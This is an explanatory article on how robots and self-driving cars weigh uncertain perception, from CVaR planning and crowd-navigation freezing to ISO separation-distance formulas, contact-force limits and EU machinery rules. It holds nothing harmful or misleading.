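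The score may help engineers decide what to improve. In one test, a detector's conventional score kept rising during 15 rounds of training, while its planning score barely improved after the seventh. Ten drivers also compared 258 pairs of scenes whose errors the new score and an older one ranked differently by severity. The drivers agreed with the new score in 61% to 82% of comparisons, depending on which older score it was compared with. But the results depend on the planner and its utilities. If a planner gives too little weight to passing close to people, the score will count a missed pedestrian as a minor error.

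### Putting a price on injury

Many people object to measuring a child's injury in seconds of delay. There is no agreed figure, and the company that chooses it benefits from the time saved while other people bear the risk. Li and Yang call finite values "a practical necessity even for life-related scenarios", because an infinite value would rule out every action with any chance of a death.

Supporters can also reply that fixed limits imply a judgment about how much worse one error is than another, without stating it. A rule to brake when the chance of a child exceeds 5% is optimal only if hitting a child is 19 times as bad as braking for nothing, and few people would defend that figure if they saw it written down. Some choices also don't depend on the exact figure. In the example above, a robot with a 5% estimate should look again first whether hitting a child counts as 100,000 seconds or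 a million. With the higher figure, it should wait for at least two "box" readings before passing.

Neither reply settles who should bear the risk. Adding up costs treats a customer's delay and a stranger's injury as if they fell on the same person. Someone who thinks pedestrians have a right not to face more than a certain risk will want to cap that risk as well as count it in the total.

### Probabilities too small to check

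When one error is much worse than another, the decision depends on very small probabilities. If hitting a person is 100,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the vehicle should brake whenever the probability of a person is above about 0.001%. To be 95% confident that children make up less than 0.001% of the objects a classifier scores that low, engineers would need about 300,000 such objects with no children among them. An overconfident classifier could easily give a real child a score below the threshold. Shah and colleagues note that planners that use uncertainty may be sensitive to poor calibration. The optimizer's curse adds to the problem.

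Engineers can correct some of these errors. Elkan describes a common type of classifier whose probabilities are too close to 0 or 1 but usually rank cases correctly, and recommends finding the threshold by experiment. If children in recorded data often score 0.1%, the robot can brake at 0.1%, even if that score isn't an accurate probability. This doesn't help if a child in a cardboard costume scores lower than most boxes.

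Elkan also shows how to adjust probabilities when a class becomes more common. Suppose 1 in 100 low shapes in the training data was a child, but 1 in 10 is a child outside a school. The odds of a child are then 11 times higher, and an estimated probability of 3% becomes 25%. The correction assumes that children and boxes look the same in both places, and that somebody knows the new rate.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

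Another reply is to replace the plain average with a measure that gives more weight to the worst outcomes. One such measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share α of outcomes. Suppose a planner samples 100 futures for each of two routes. The close pass has a cost of 0 in 99 futures and 200 in the other, for an average of 2. The detour always has a cost of 3. The plain average therefore favours the close pass. With α = 0.05, CVaR averages the worst five futures and favours the detour, with a cost of 3 against 40 for the close pass. *RCSP* (2026) uses this kind of measure for robots among moving obstacles, subtracting a multiple of the CVaR from the robot's expected progress. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies CVaR to planning over beliefs.

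CVaR also gives some protection against wrong probabilities. It equals the highest average cost possible if each outcome could be up to 1/α times as likely as stated. With α at 5%, the planner acts as if the bad outcome of the close pass had a probability of 20% instead of 1%, and 20% of 200 is again 40. In the stop-or-pass example, the same factor of 20 lowers the threshold for stopping from 3% to 0.15%. CVaR doesn't help if the stated probability is zero or a thousand times too low. Sampling can also miss rare outcomes. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 samples.

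A planner can also use CVaR as a constraint, which works much like a safety margin. If the gap to an obstacle is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of the smallest 5% of gaps is about μ − 2.06σ. If σ is 10 centimetres, the robot must keep an estimated gap of 21 centimetres for that average to stay above zero. A 5% chance constraint would require only 16 centimetres, because it limits how often the robot hits something but not how badly.

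Kelkar, Dokania and Nakka (2026) report in *Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments* that planning with CVaR reduced risk by more than about 97% in simulations and hardware tests. They measured risk by CVaR itself, so the figure shows that the planner achieved its objective, not that accidents fell by 97%.

### Where prices and margins disagree

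Weighing costs can make a robot more cautious than a fixed margin does. Suppose the chance that an object is a child is only 0.1%, low enough for the software to drop "child" from its set of possible labels. A planner that uses a fixed margin then keeps the distance it would keep from a box and takes the shortest path. With the costs used above, the close pass still has an expected cost of one second, compared with less than 0.02 seconds for a detour where there is room to go wide, so a planner that weighs costs takes the detour.

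The advantage shifts to the second planner when caution keeps the vehicle from reaching its goal. If the engineers have too few recorded cases to calculate a finite margin, the first planner can't pass at all. The second can use a rough probability, slow down, look again and perhaps creep past. Whether that is sensible depends on how rough the probability is.

*When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) compares similar strategies in simulated lane merges and junctions without signals. The car doesn't know how aggressive the other driver is, but it can find out by edging forward and watching the response. In the full method, the required CVaR margin shrinks as the car learns more about the driver.

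| Version of the planner | Collisions | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on its best guess | 5.6% | 78.4% | 5.01 s |
| Fixed CVaR margin | 0.5% | 86.7% | 7.92 s |
| Seeks information, without the adaptive margin | 2.1% | 88.2% | 6.21 s |
| Seeks information and adapts its margin | 0.9% | 92.9% | 5.63 s |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the full method gives a favourable balance between safety and efficiency. That depends on how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a collision. Compared with the fixed margin, the full method saved 2.3 seconds per run but raised the collision rate by 0.4 percentage points. On those two figures alone, it is better only if avoiding a collision is worth less than about ten minutes of delay. The full method also had fewer runs that failed without a collision, but even if each of those failures counted as a minute lost, the break-even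 point would be under half an hour. By almost any realistic estimate, avoiding a car crash is worth more than that, so weighing the harms by their probability favours the fixed margin in this experiment.

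## The case that too much caution also causes harm

The fixed margin did better in the merging experiment partly because its only drawback was a few seconds of delay. Critics of automatic caution reply that caution often does more harm than that. If a car brakes hard for a shadow, the driver behind may run into it, and a robot that swerves away from one person may swerve into another. The critics object to any rule that makes a robot more cautious whenever it is less certain, regardless of what the extra caution will do.

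### The freezing robot problem

In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described a failure they called the freezing robot problem. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner rejects every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements.

Part of the cause is the way forecasts spread. Suppose the delivery robot's estimate of a pedestrian's position has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction, and its estimate of the pedestrian's velocity has one of 0.3 metres per second. With no new readings, the standard deviation of the predicted position after *t* seconds, in metres, is

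$$\sigma(t)=\sqrt{0.1^2+(0.3\,t)^2}$$

A circle that should contain the pedestrian 95% of the time has a radius of about 2.45σ, which is 0.8 metres one second ahead and 2.9 metres four seconds ahead. At four seconds, the circle around a single pedestrian in the middle of a five-metre sidewalk therefore spans the whole sidewalk, and the circles around a few more people block any way around. Fan, Cheng and colleagues call this an uncertainty explosion in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018).

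Trautman (2013) argues in the doctoral thesis *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that shrinking the circles with better models of how people walk works in sparse crowds but fails in dense ones, however good the models become.

### Why perfect forecasts can still leave no path

Suppose three people are walking side by side towards a robot in a corridor three metres wide. If each takes up 50 centimetres and they are evenly spaced, they leave four gaps of about 37 centimetres. A robot 50 centimetres wide can't get through, even when it knows exactly where all three would walk in its absence. If one of them moves over by 20 centimetres, it can. Pedestrians do this for one another all the time, and *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) trained a model of this behaviour on recordings of real crowds.

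Trautman's general argument starts from the expected cost of a robot path $f_R$, given observations *z* of the people around it:

$$J(f_R\mid z)=\int c(f_R,f)\,p(f\mid z)\,df$$

Here *f* stands for everyone else's paths and *c* for the cost, which includes penalties for collisions. If the forecasts are perfect, the integral reduces to the cost given their true paths. Adding people to a fixed area fills it with paths that the robot has to avoid, so the cost of even the best path keeps rising. Uncertainty raises the cost further by spreading the forecast for each person over more of the area.

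"Perfect" has a narrow meaning in this argument. The forecast $p(f\mid z)$ doesn't depend on $f_R$, so it treats people's paths as settled before the robot has chosen its own. A forecast of how people would respond to each possible robot path would include their stepping aside. Trautman therefore predicts all the paths together, including the robot's:

$$p(f_R,f\mid z)\;\propto\;\psi(f_R,f)\prod_i p(f_i\mid z_i)$$

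The function ψ is the product of one factor, $1-\alpha e^{-d^2/2h^2}$, for every pair at every moment, where *d* is the distance between the two and *h* sets how much room they need. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if they are in the same place and close to 1 if they are far apart. This makes combinations of paths that include a collision very unlikely, while combinations in which everybody changes course slightly remain likely. The robot takes the next step of its own path in the most likely combination, then recalculates.

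Trautman rejected a simpler model in which people always give way, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. Under the joint model, the robot initially predicts that people will cooperate, but if someone keeps coming straight at it, the observations outweigh that prediction and the robot goes around them.

### Crowd experiments

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested these ideas in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. In each of 488 runs, a wheeled robot tried to cross six metres of floor. The team counted a run as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot because it had come within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other.

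| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts each person separately | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint forecast, one goal per person | 89 | 28% | about 42% |
| Joint forecast, several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% | about 32% |

The last column is a rough recalculation from the published counts. More of the joint planners' runs were in thin crowds, so the column estimates how they would have done with the first planner's mix of crowd densities. By this estimate, the better joint planner halved the share of unsafe runs instead of cutting it by two-thirds.

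The planner with separate forecasts often found no safe path through the crowd, so it crept along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid collisions. A fourth planner could only drive straight ahead at up to 0.3 metres per second, slow down or stop. It had no unsafe runs, but it made no progress through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. In this experiment, caution was dangerous when it led to evasive movement, but not when the robot only slowed down or stopped.

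People driving the robot by remote control did better than every planner. Above about 0.8 people per square metre, all the planners that tried to weave through the crowd failed consistently. Cooperation also depended on people noticing the robot. Patrons had barely noticed an earlier version, so the team gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. The operator's presence a few metres away probably affected the crowd too.

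Later simulations support the claim that good tracking is not enough. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, put 11 to 21 simulated pedestrians in an arena three metres square and gave a classical planner everyone's exact position and velocity. As the crowd grew, the planner still spent more of its time frozen, and its success rate, the share of runs in which it reached its goal without a collision, fell from 95.2% to 74.8%. A learned planner's success rate fell only from 96.2% to 86.4%. During training, its penalty for being close to people became weaker as the crowd became denser. When trained without that adjustment, it succeeded in 80.4% of runs in the densest crowd. The difference suggests that the adjustment helped, but results without it varied by about seven percentage points between repetitions.

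Robots may be able to avoid freezing without relying on pedestrians to make room, at least in moderate crowds. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) present a method that predicts where pedestrians are about to close in and steers the robot away before it gets there. They report over 80% less freezing than with earlier methods.

Field tests are encouraging but less informative. In *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (2025), Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues drove a robot that models people's reactions for 6.73 kilometres around a Munich campus. Operators took over 49 times, or about once every 137 metres. More than half of the takeovers were on sidewalks. The team attributes these to the robot's inability to detect downward steps. The robot detected only about three people at a time on average, so the test involved few dense crowds. *HiCrowd* (2026) reports 20 trials in a busy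 science museum, often among about ten people, with no collisions or freezing. But a supervisor held the robot's handle throughout, and visitors may have been making room for the supervisor.

### Braking for hazards that aren't there

At road speeds, false alarms are a bigger worry than freezing. Suppose a car's detector checks the road ahead ten times a second, and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of registering a hazard that doesn't exist. The detector makes 36,000 checks an hour, so if the errors are independent and the car brakes hard for each one, it will brake unnecessarily 3.6 times an hour on average.

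Suppose one in 5,000 of these stops causes a rear-end crash, and the detector prevents one collision every 10,000 hours. The car would then cause about seven crashes for each one it prevented. That could still be worthwhile if the seven were minor and the one would have killed somebody, but we would have to compare their severity before calling it the safe choice. Road records include real cases of needless braking. Giving injury a heavy weight favors a lower threshold for braking, which produces more false alarms.

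The usual remedy for false alarms is to wait until several checks in a row agree. This works extremely well if errors are independent, but often they aren't, because a reflection that causes one false alarm may still be there a tenth of a second later. The last column of the next table assumes that, after one false alarm, the next check has a 50% chance of repeating it.

| Checks that must agree | Added delay | Distance at 40 mph | False braking if errors are independent | False braking if errors persist |
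|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 3.6 times an hour | 1.8 times an hour |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 1.8 m | Once in 2,800 hours | 0.9 times an hour |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 3.6 m | Once in 28 million hours | Once in 2.2 hours |
| 12 | 1.1 s | 20 m | Practically never | Once in 1,100 hours |

(The first row has half as many separate events because persistent errors come in runs of two on average.) Each extra check now only halves false alarms, and getting down to one false alarm in 1,000 hours takes twelve.

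Missed detections lengthen the delay. If the detector registers a real pedestrian in 90% of checks, twelve consecutive detections take about 2.4 seconds on average. In that time a car at 40 mph covers about 44 metres, more than the 33 metres it needs to stop. A rule that allows a few gaps would be faster but would let through more false alarms.

The car can brake gently while it waits, instead of doing nothing as Uber's car did during action suppression in Tempe. If it brakes at 2 m/s² for the 1.1 seconds and then at half the acceleration of gravity, it stops nearly nine metres shorter than if it had held its speed while waiting. If the alarm is false, the car briefly loses about 5 mph, and the driver behind has much more time to react.

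### Staying safe without stopping

Gentle braking keeps both options open, and a planner can do the same more systematically. An ordinary plan is a single path that has to suit every possibility. A contingency plan has a shared first part and then branches, with a different continuation for each possibility. Following the description in *RACP* (2024), the planner minimises

$$J_{\text{shared}}(a)+\sum_k p_k\,J_k(a,b_k)$$

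where *a* is the shared part, $b_k$ the continuation if possibility *k* turns out to be true, and $p_k$ its probability.

Suppose a car at 40 mph detects an unidentified shape 60 metres ahead. It needs 33 metres to stop, so it can drive on for about 1.5 seconds, and record 15 more images, before it has to brake. Under a branching plan, the car drives on for at most those 1.5 seconds, then brakes unless it has ruled out a person. Suppose also that stopping adds 20 seconds to the trip and there is a 30% chance that the shape is a person. Stopping at once always adds the full 20 seconds, while the branching plan adds six on average if the new images settle the question, and no more than 20 if they don't. A real car would have to branch slightly earlier, to allow for the delay in its brakes.

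The result depends heavily on when the plan branches. *RACP* assumes that the uncertainty has disappeared by then, which is optimistic when something is hard to identify, such as a child in a cardboard costume. A car that branches too early commits before it has enough information, while one that branches too late keeps allowing for possibilities it has already ruled out. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) gives the plan several branching times, because the intentions of different road users become clear at different moments. In its tests, this raised the share of successful interactions from 66% to 94%.

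Moving can also reduce the uncertainty. Successive images from one spot tend to repeat the same error, so the delivery robot may learn more about the brown shape from one image taken a metre to the side than from ten more taken where it stands. *Occlusion-Aware Consistent Model Predictive Control for Robot Navigation in Occluded Obstacle-Dense Environments* (2025) presents a method that plans several paths around places where something hidden might emerge, such as the driveway behind a wall.

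Robots already move in this way when they are unsure of their own position. A crowd can hide the walls and corners that a robot uses to locate itself, so standing still may leave it lost. Fan and colleagues' robot then heads for a place that has many recognisable corners and that it can reach through the crowd without a long detour. In *Curiosity-based Robot Navigation under Uncertainty in Crowded Environments*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2022) add a term to the cost function that draws the robot towards landmarks when its position uncertainty passes a threshold, while another term keeps it away from crowds. Greater uncertainty changes where these robots go but doesn't necessarily slow them down.

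Relying on people to step aside is riskier when the robot may have misidentified what is in front of it. A child facing a wall won't move for a robot, and neither will a box that the robot has mistaken for a person. One precaution, used in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), is to train robots among simulated people who ignore them, so that the robots can't learn to push through and rely on people to move.

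### Are the margins at fault, or the forecasts?

Those who favour margins reply that robots freeze because their forecasts are poor or slow. A margin of 2.9 metres is absurd because the forecast behind it is four seconds old, and a robot that updates its forecasts ten times a second never has to act on one that old. *Anticipatory Navigation in Crowds by Probabilistic Prediction of Pedestrian Future Movements* (2020) provides some support for this. In simulated crowds, a planner with probabilistic forecasts froze less than two planners without them.

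Tests on real robots are less clear. *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Aslam, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) compared a learned forecast of pedestrians' movements with the assumption that they keep walking at the same velocity. With one pedestrian, the delivery robot kept 62% more distance and finished 21% faster when it used the learned forecast, as expected if the reply is right. With two or three pedestrians, it kept about 40% more distance but took 14–26% longer. There were only three or four scenes for each number of pedestrians, so the times are rough estimates.

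Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, ran a similar comparison with one to three people in a small laboratory space. The better forecast reduced average position error by 17–34%, but the robot's safety and travel time were indistinguishable from those with constant-velocity forecasts. This is evidence that modest improvements in forecasting bring little benefit, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from much larger ones.

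Faster updates didn't keep the stop-or-go planner in the cafeteria from stalling either. It replanned about ten times a second and looked only half a second ahead, so the uncertainty in its forecasts had little time to grow. It probably stalled partly because it couldn't steer.

The reply is therefore right about sparse settings but wrong about dense crowds, where the robot's actions affect how much room it has. The problem there is that the planner draws its margins around forecasts that ignore people's reactions to the robot. It could use joint forecasts of people and the robot instead, and interaction-aware conformal prediction is a step in that direction. This problem with crowds is not an argument against giving a crouching child more room on an empty sidewalk.

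## The case for protection that does not depend on the robot's recognition

Safety margins, estimates of expected harm and forecasts of pedestrians' movements all depend on the robot's estimate of what is around it, and any of them can fail if the software classifies a child as a box with high confidence. Industrial safety engineers have mostly avoided this problem by making robot arms slow down or stop for anything that enters their space, so the robot doesn't need to identify it. On this view, nobody's safety should depend on the label, so uncertainty about the label shouldn't change how a robot behaves near people.

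### The order of protective measures

Engineers consider protective measures in a fixed order, and use each one only for the danger that the earlier ones leave:

1. Remove the hazard. A conveyor can bring parts out to the workers so that nobody has to go near the arm, or a weaker motor may be enough for the job.
2. Put a fence around whatever is still dangerous.
3. Fit the gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens.
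4. Cut the power before anyone goes in to clean or repair the robot. Each worker puts a personal padlock on the main switch and keeps the key, so nobody else can restart it.
5. Use sensors to slow or stop the robot where people have to work beside it while it runs.

A fence protects people without having to detect them. An interlock only has to register whether a gate is open, and engineers can wire it so that a broken cable has the same effect as an open gate. Detecting people with a sensor is much harder, because they may be in many positions, sometimes in dust or poor light, and the sensor must detect them early enough for the robot to stop.

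Some work still needs people and robots in the same space. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* covers three ways of fastening collars to an aircraft fuselage: behind fences, with fixed sensors, and with a safety zone that changes as the robot works. Some of the fasteners are hard to reach, which is a reason to divide the job between a person and a robot.

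The main document on shared workspaces is ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. Its contents list, in iTeh's *Robots and robotic devices*, lists eliminating hazards before four ways of sharing a space. The robot can stand still while a person is in the space, or move only when a person guides it by hand. It can slow down or stop as somebody approaches, which the specification calls speed and separation monitoring. Engineers can also limit the robot's power and force so that contact does not injure anyone.

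### What makes a sensor safety-rated

A common sensor for this job is a laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across the floor and checks whether anything is inside a set zone. Existing sensors can tell people from objects only with difficulty or not at all, according to *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021). A robot therefore slows down for a passing driverless cart just as it would for a person.

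The manufacturer of a safety-rated sensor has shown what the sensor does when part of it breaks. ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 grade such devices by how often they may fail dangerously. Robot makers have usually worked to a grade called performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Manufacturers typically reach this grade by duplicating the circuits and having each check the other, so that a single fault stops the robot instead of disabling the protection. They also have to use the device's longest possible reaction time, not its average.

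Learned classifiers rarely qualify, mainly because they can fail when nothing is broken. If a network labels a crouching person in a grey coat as a box, a second copy will make the same mistake. Engineers can test a laser scanner with a dark rod of the smallest size it has to detect, but no test object can represent every posture, coat and lighting condition. Testing through use takes too long. To be 95% confident of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, engineers would need three million hours of operation without one. That is about 340 years of continuous operation for one robot or four months for a thousand, and the result would apply only to the conditions in which those robots worked. Retraining the network would make most of that evidence obsolete.

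### How far away the robot must begin to stop

For speed and separation monitoring, ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for the protective separation distance, the shortest permissible distance between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has incorporated the specification. The formula is

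$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* rewrites the first three terms using speeds and times:

$$S_p = (v_h+v_r)\,T_r + \left(v_h+\tfrac{1}{2}v_r\right)T_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The person approaches at speed $v_h$ and the robot at speed $v_r$. The system takes time $T_r$ to react, and the robot then takes time $T_s$ to stop. The second term uses half the robot's speed because a robot braking at a constant rate averages half its initial speed.

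Suppose an arm is moving towards a worker at 1 metre per second, the system reacts in 0.2 seconds, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. If the sensors can't measure the worker's speed, engineers assume a brisk walk of 1.6 metres per second.

| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.5 | 0.80 m |
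| $S_r$ | The robot's movement while the system reacts | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
| $S_s$ | The robot's movement while it brakes | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| *C* | How far a hand can reach in before the sensor registers it | 8 × (30 − 14) mm | 0.13 m |
| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty in the person's position | Assumed | 0.10 m |
| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty in the robot's position | Assumed | 0.01 m |
| $S_p$ | Total | | 1.39 m |

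(The calculation for *C* is the usual one for a light curtain, a row of parallel beams, that can detect objects 30 millimetres across.)

Doubling the uncertainty in the person's position adds 10 centimetres, or 7%, for a total of 1.49 metres. Doubling the reaction time adds 52 centimetres, or 37%, because the person and the robot approach each other at 2.6 metres per second during that time. A sensor that takes longer to produce a more accurate position can therefore increase the distance. The formula treats every object as a person, so it has no term for the probability that the object is one.

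The distance is cautious, since it is calculated as if every error acted in the worst direction at once, but it doesn't cover the worst case. Somebody running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres in the half-second before the arm stopped, and would reach the arm while it was still moving.

### The cost of treating everything as a person

Stopping for carts and pallets wastes time, so researchers have tried to make the formula depend on recognition again. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose multiplying $S_h$ by a number *T*, which is 1 for a person and 0 for a machine. They calculate that this could more than halve the distance for a cart. In the example above, the distance would fall from 1.39 metres to 0.59.

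They tested the idea with two small thermal cameras, setting *T* to 1 if anything in view was warmer than 24 °C. They point out that if a warm motor makes a cart look like a person, the robot only loses time. Missing a person is dangerous, because with *T* at 0 the robot would let them come within 0.59 metres before it began to stop. Beyond two metres, one camera gave much the same reading for a person as for an empty room. The other, which had a narrower view, detected a person up to four metres away.

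Himmelsbach and colleagues also suggest that *T* could be the probability that the object is a person. This would average the distance, whereas weighing each possibility by its probability should average the harm. With a 30% chance of a person, the robot would allow for 24 centimetres of walking, even though a person may walk 80 centimetres.

Bricher and Müller (2025) measured how much time recognition could save in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*. A robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked beside it. Four learned methods used a colour and depth camera to locate the person, and the arm slowed down whenever the person came too close. The reaction times below are measured up to the point when the arm has slowed.

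| How the system located the person | Longest reaction time | Walking distance in that time | Depth error | Average time for the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 40 cm | 24.8 s |
| Outline of the body | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 33 cm | 25.6 s |
| Positions of the joints | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 21 cm | 22.8 s |
| Outline of each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 15 cm | 22.8 s |
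| Laser scanner | | | | 27.0 s |
| No sensor, always slow | | | | 35.1 s |

Outlining each body part reduced the depth error by about 5 centimetres compared with locating the joints, but the robot reacted more slowly, which let a person walk 81 centimetres further before it responded. The job took equally long with both methods because the joint method often lost body parts that were hidden from the camera, and the robot arm then slowed down unnecessarily.

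The best learned methods took about 4 seconds (15%) less than the scanner. The scanner itself saved 8 seconds compared with running the robot slowly all the time, so most of the time saved did not depend on recognition. Bricher and Müller tested only one person and one task, and say that their system is neither certified nor ready for use. In certain poses, the software didn't detect the person at all.

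### Limits for robots that may touch people

If a robot can't hurt anyone by touching them, a missed detection matters much less. ISO/TS 15066, as reproduced by Certifico, distinguishes quasi-static contact, where the robot can clamp a body part against something, from transient contact, where the body part is free to recoil.

Bricher and Müller set speed limits for their robot arm by driving it into a measuring device and comparing the force and pressure with the specification's limits for clamping. The resulting speed limits were 5 centimetres per second near a person's head and lower legs, 10 near the chest, arms and hands, and 20 near the thighs. These figures apply only to that robot arm, tool and task.

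For transient contact, a simple spring model gives a rough limit. If the energy of the impact all goes into compressing the body, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2=\frac{F^2}{2k}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad v_{max}=\frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}},\qquad \mu=\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

where *F* is the peak force, *k* the stiffness of the body part, and $m_R$ and $m_H$ the moving masses of the robot and the person. Suppose the limit is 280 newtons and the chest takes 25 newtons to compress by a millimetre. An arm with a moving mass of 20 kilograms that hits a 40-kilogram torso could move at up to 0.48 metres per second. With half the moving mass, it could move at 0.63.

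Under the same model, an empty 36-kilogram Starship delivery robot that hit a 20-kilogram child at its usual 1.8 metres per second would exert a peak force of about 1,000 newtons, well over three times the limit. To stay within the limit, the robot would have to slow to about 0.5 metres per second, and probably further, because a child's chest may tolerate less force and a wall behind the child could turn the contact into clamping. A soft bumper that cut the overall stiffness to a quarter would halve the force.

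The delivery robot could pass the brown shape without deciding what it was if it drove the four metres nearest the shape at 0.5 metres per second. Slowing down would add about six seconds to the trip, whether the classifier put the probability that the shape was a child at 30% or zero.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 divides robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions. It also specifies how to measure the maximum force of a Class I robot, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*.

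### A brake that can overrule the planner

A car is too heavy and fast for contact limits to protect people, but designers can give it a separate emergency brake. The brake has its own sensor and computer and connects directly to the wheels. It checks whether anything solid is within the car's stopping distance, and the main planner can't switch it off or release it. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency brake before the Tempe crash. Because the separate brake acts late and often hard, it can supplement a good planner but not replace one. False alarms are another drawback.

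A second layer helps less if it fails at the same moments as the first. Suppose the main system misses one person in 1,000 and the brake misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, both miss one person in 100,000. But suppose a tenth of the main system's misses have a cause that also defeats the brake, such as glare, a dirty windscreen in front of both sensors, or a van that hides the person from both. Then the brake fails in about 11% of the cases where the car needs it, and the two systems together miss about one person in 9,000.

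*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI is supposed to brake for people. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver brakes just in time. The driver shares no sensors or training data with the system and so adds a useful second layer of protection. But a driver who relies on the automatic brake may stop watching, as Uber's operator did, and then the two layers are no longer independent.

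### Where fences and stopping rules do not fit

The separation formula also shows how poorly these methods suit streets. A car at 40 mph that reacts in half a second and brakes at half the acceleration of gravity takes about 4.2 seconds to stop. In that time a pedestrian can walk 6.6 metres. If the car had to allow for every pedestrian walking into its path, it couldn't pass anybody on the sidewalk at that speed. It has to predict that most people will stay where they are, which requires some form of recognition. The delivery robot stops in under 0.6 seconds, including 0.2 seconds to react, so it has to allow for only about 0.9 metres of walking.

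Home robots move slowly, but their job often involves touching people. A robot that helps a person out of bed can't be fenced off, and the people around it may be children or visitors with no training. ISO 10218-2, the part of the industrial robot standard that covers complete robot systems, does not apply where the public has access (ISO, 2025).

Cutting the power is the most basic protective measure, but it can be dangerous with a walking robot. An arm bolted to the floor normally locks its brakes and stays put, but a two-legged robot falls over. If a 70-kilogram humanoid 1.7 metres tall topples like a uniform rod, it releases about 580 joules, about 250 times the energy of the 20-kilogram arm moving at its contact limit, and its head reaches about 7 metres per second. If a person triggers the stop by standing close to the robot, it may fall on them.

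### Standards for humanoid robots

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It is still a committee draft. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028.

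Each existing standard covers only part of the problem. According to the proposal for the new standard, in MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot that moves around. But the new draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and for homes it refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482, on service robots. According to ISO, a new edition of ISO 13482 that sets requirements for physical contact is in its final approval phase. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards body ASTM, Prather argued that the standards then in force overlooked balance and untrained users.

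### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. BAuA, Germany's occupational safety institute, says in *The new European Machinery Regulation* that the regulation adds requirements for AI-driven and autonomous machines because the earlier rules didn't cover them adequately.

The regulation doesn't ban learned safety components. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that an outside body must assess. They include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machinery with such systems built in. A person detector that keeps learning while it protects workers would need this assessment. It is less clear whether a network that stops learning before it goes on sale would need it too.

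A second EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, has since amended both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It removes machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so in principle manufacturers no longer need a separate assessment under that act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

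Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that this leaves workers without equivalent protection in the meantime. They are right that the Machinery Regulation doesn't yet have the AI Act's detailed rules on matters such as training data. But according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the act's rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products don't apply until 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline and its rules take effect at once, workers will wait little or no longer than they would have under the act, and the more serious question is whether the new requirements will be weaker.

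Until the Commission acts, manufacturers may rely on technical standards written for the AI Act. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of these standards for high-risk systems. It covers a company's quality management and includes no test of whether a detector will stop a machine when somebody steps in front of it.

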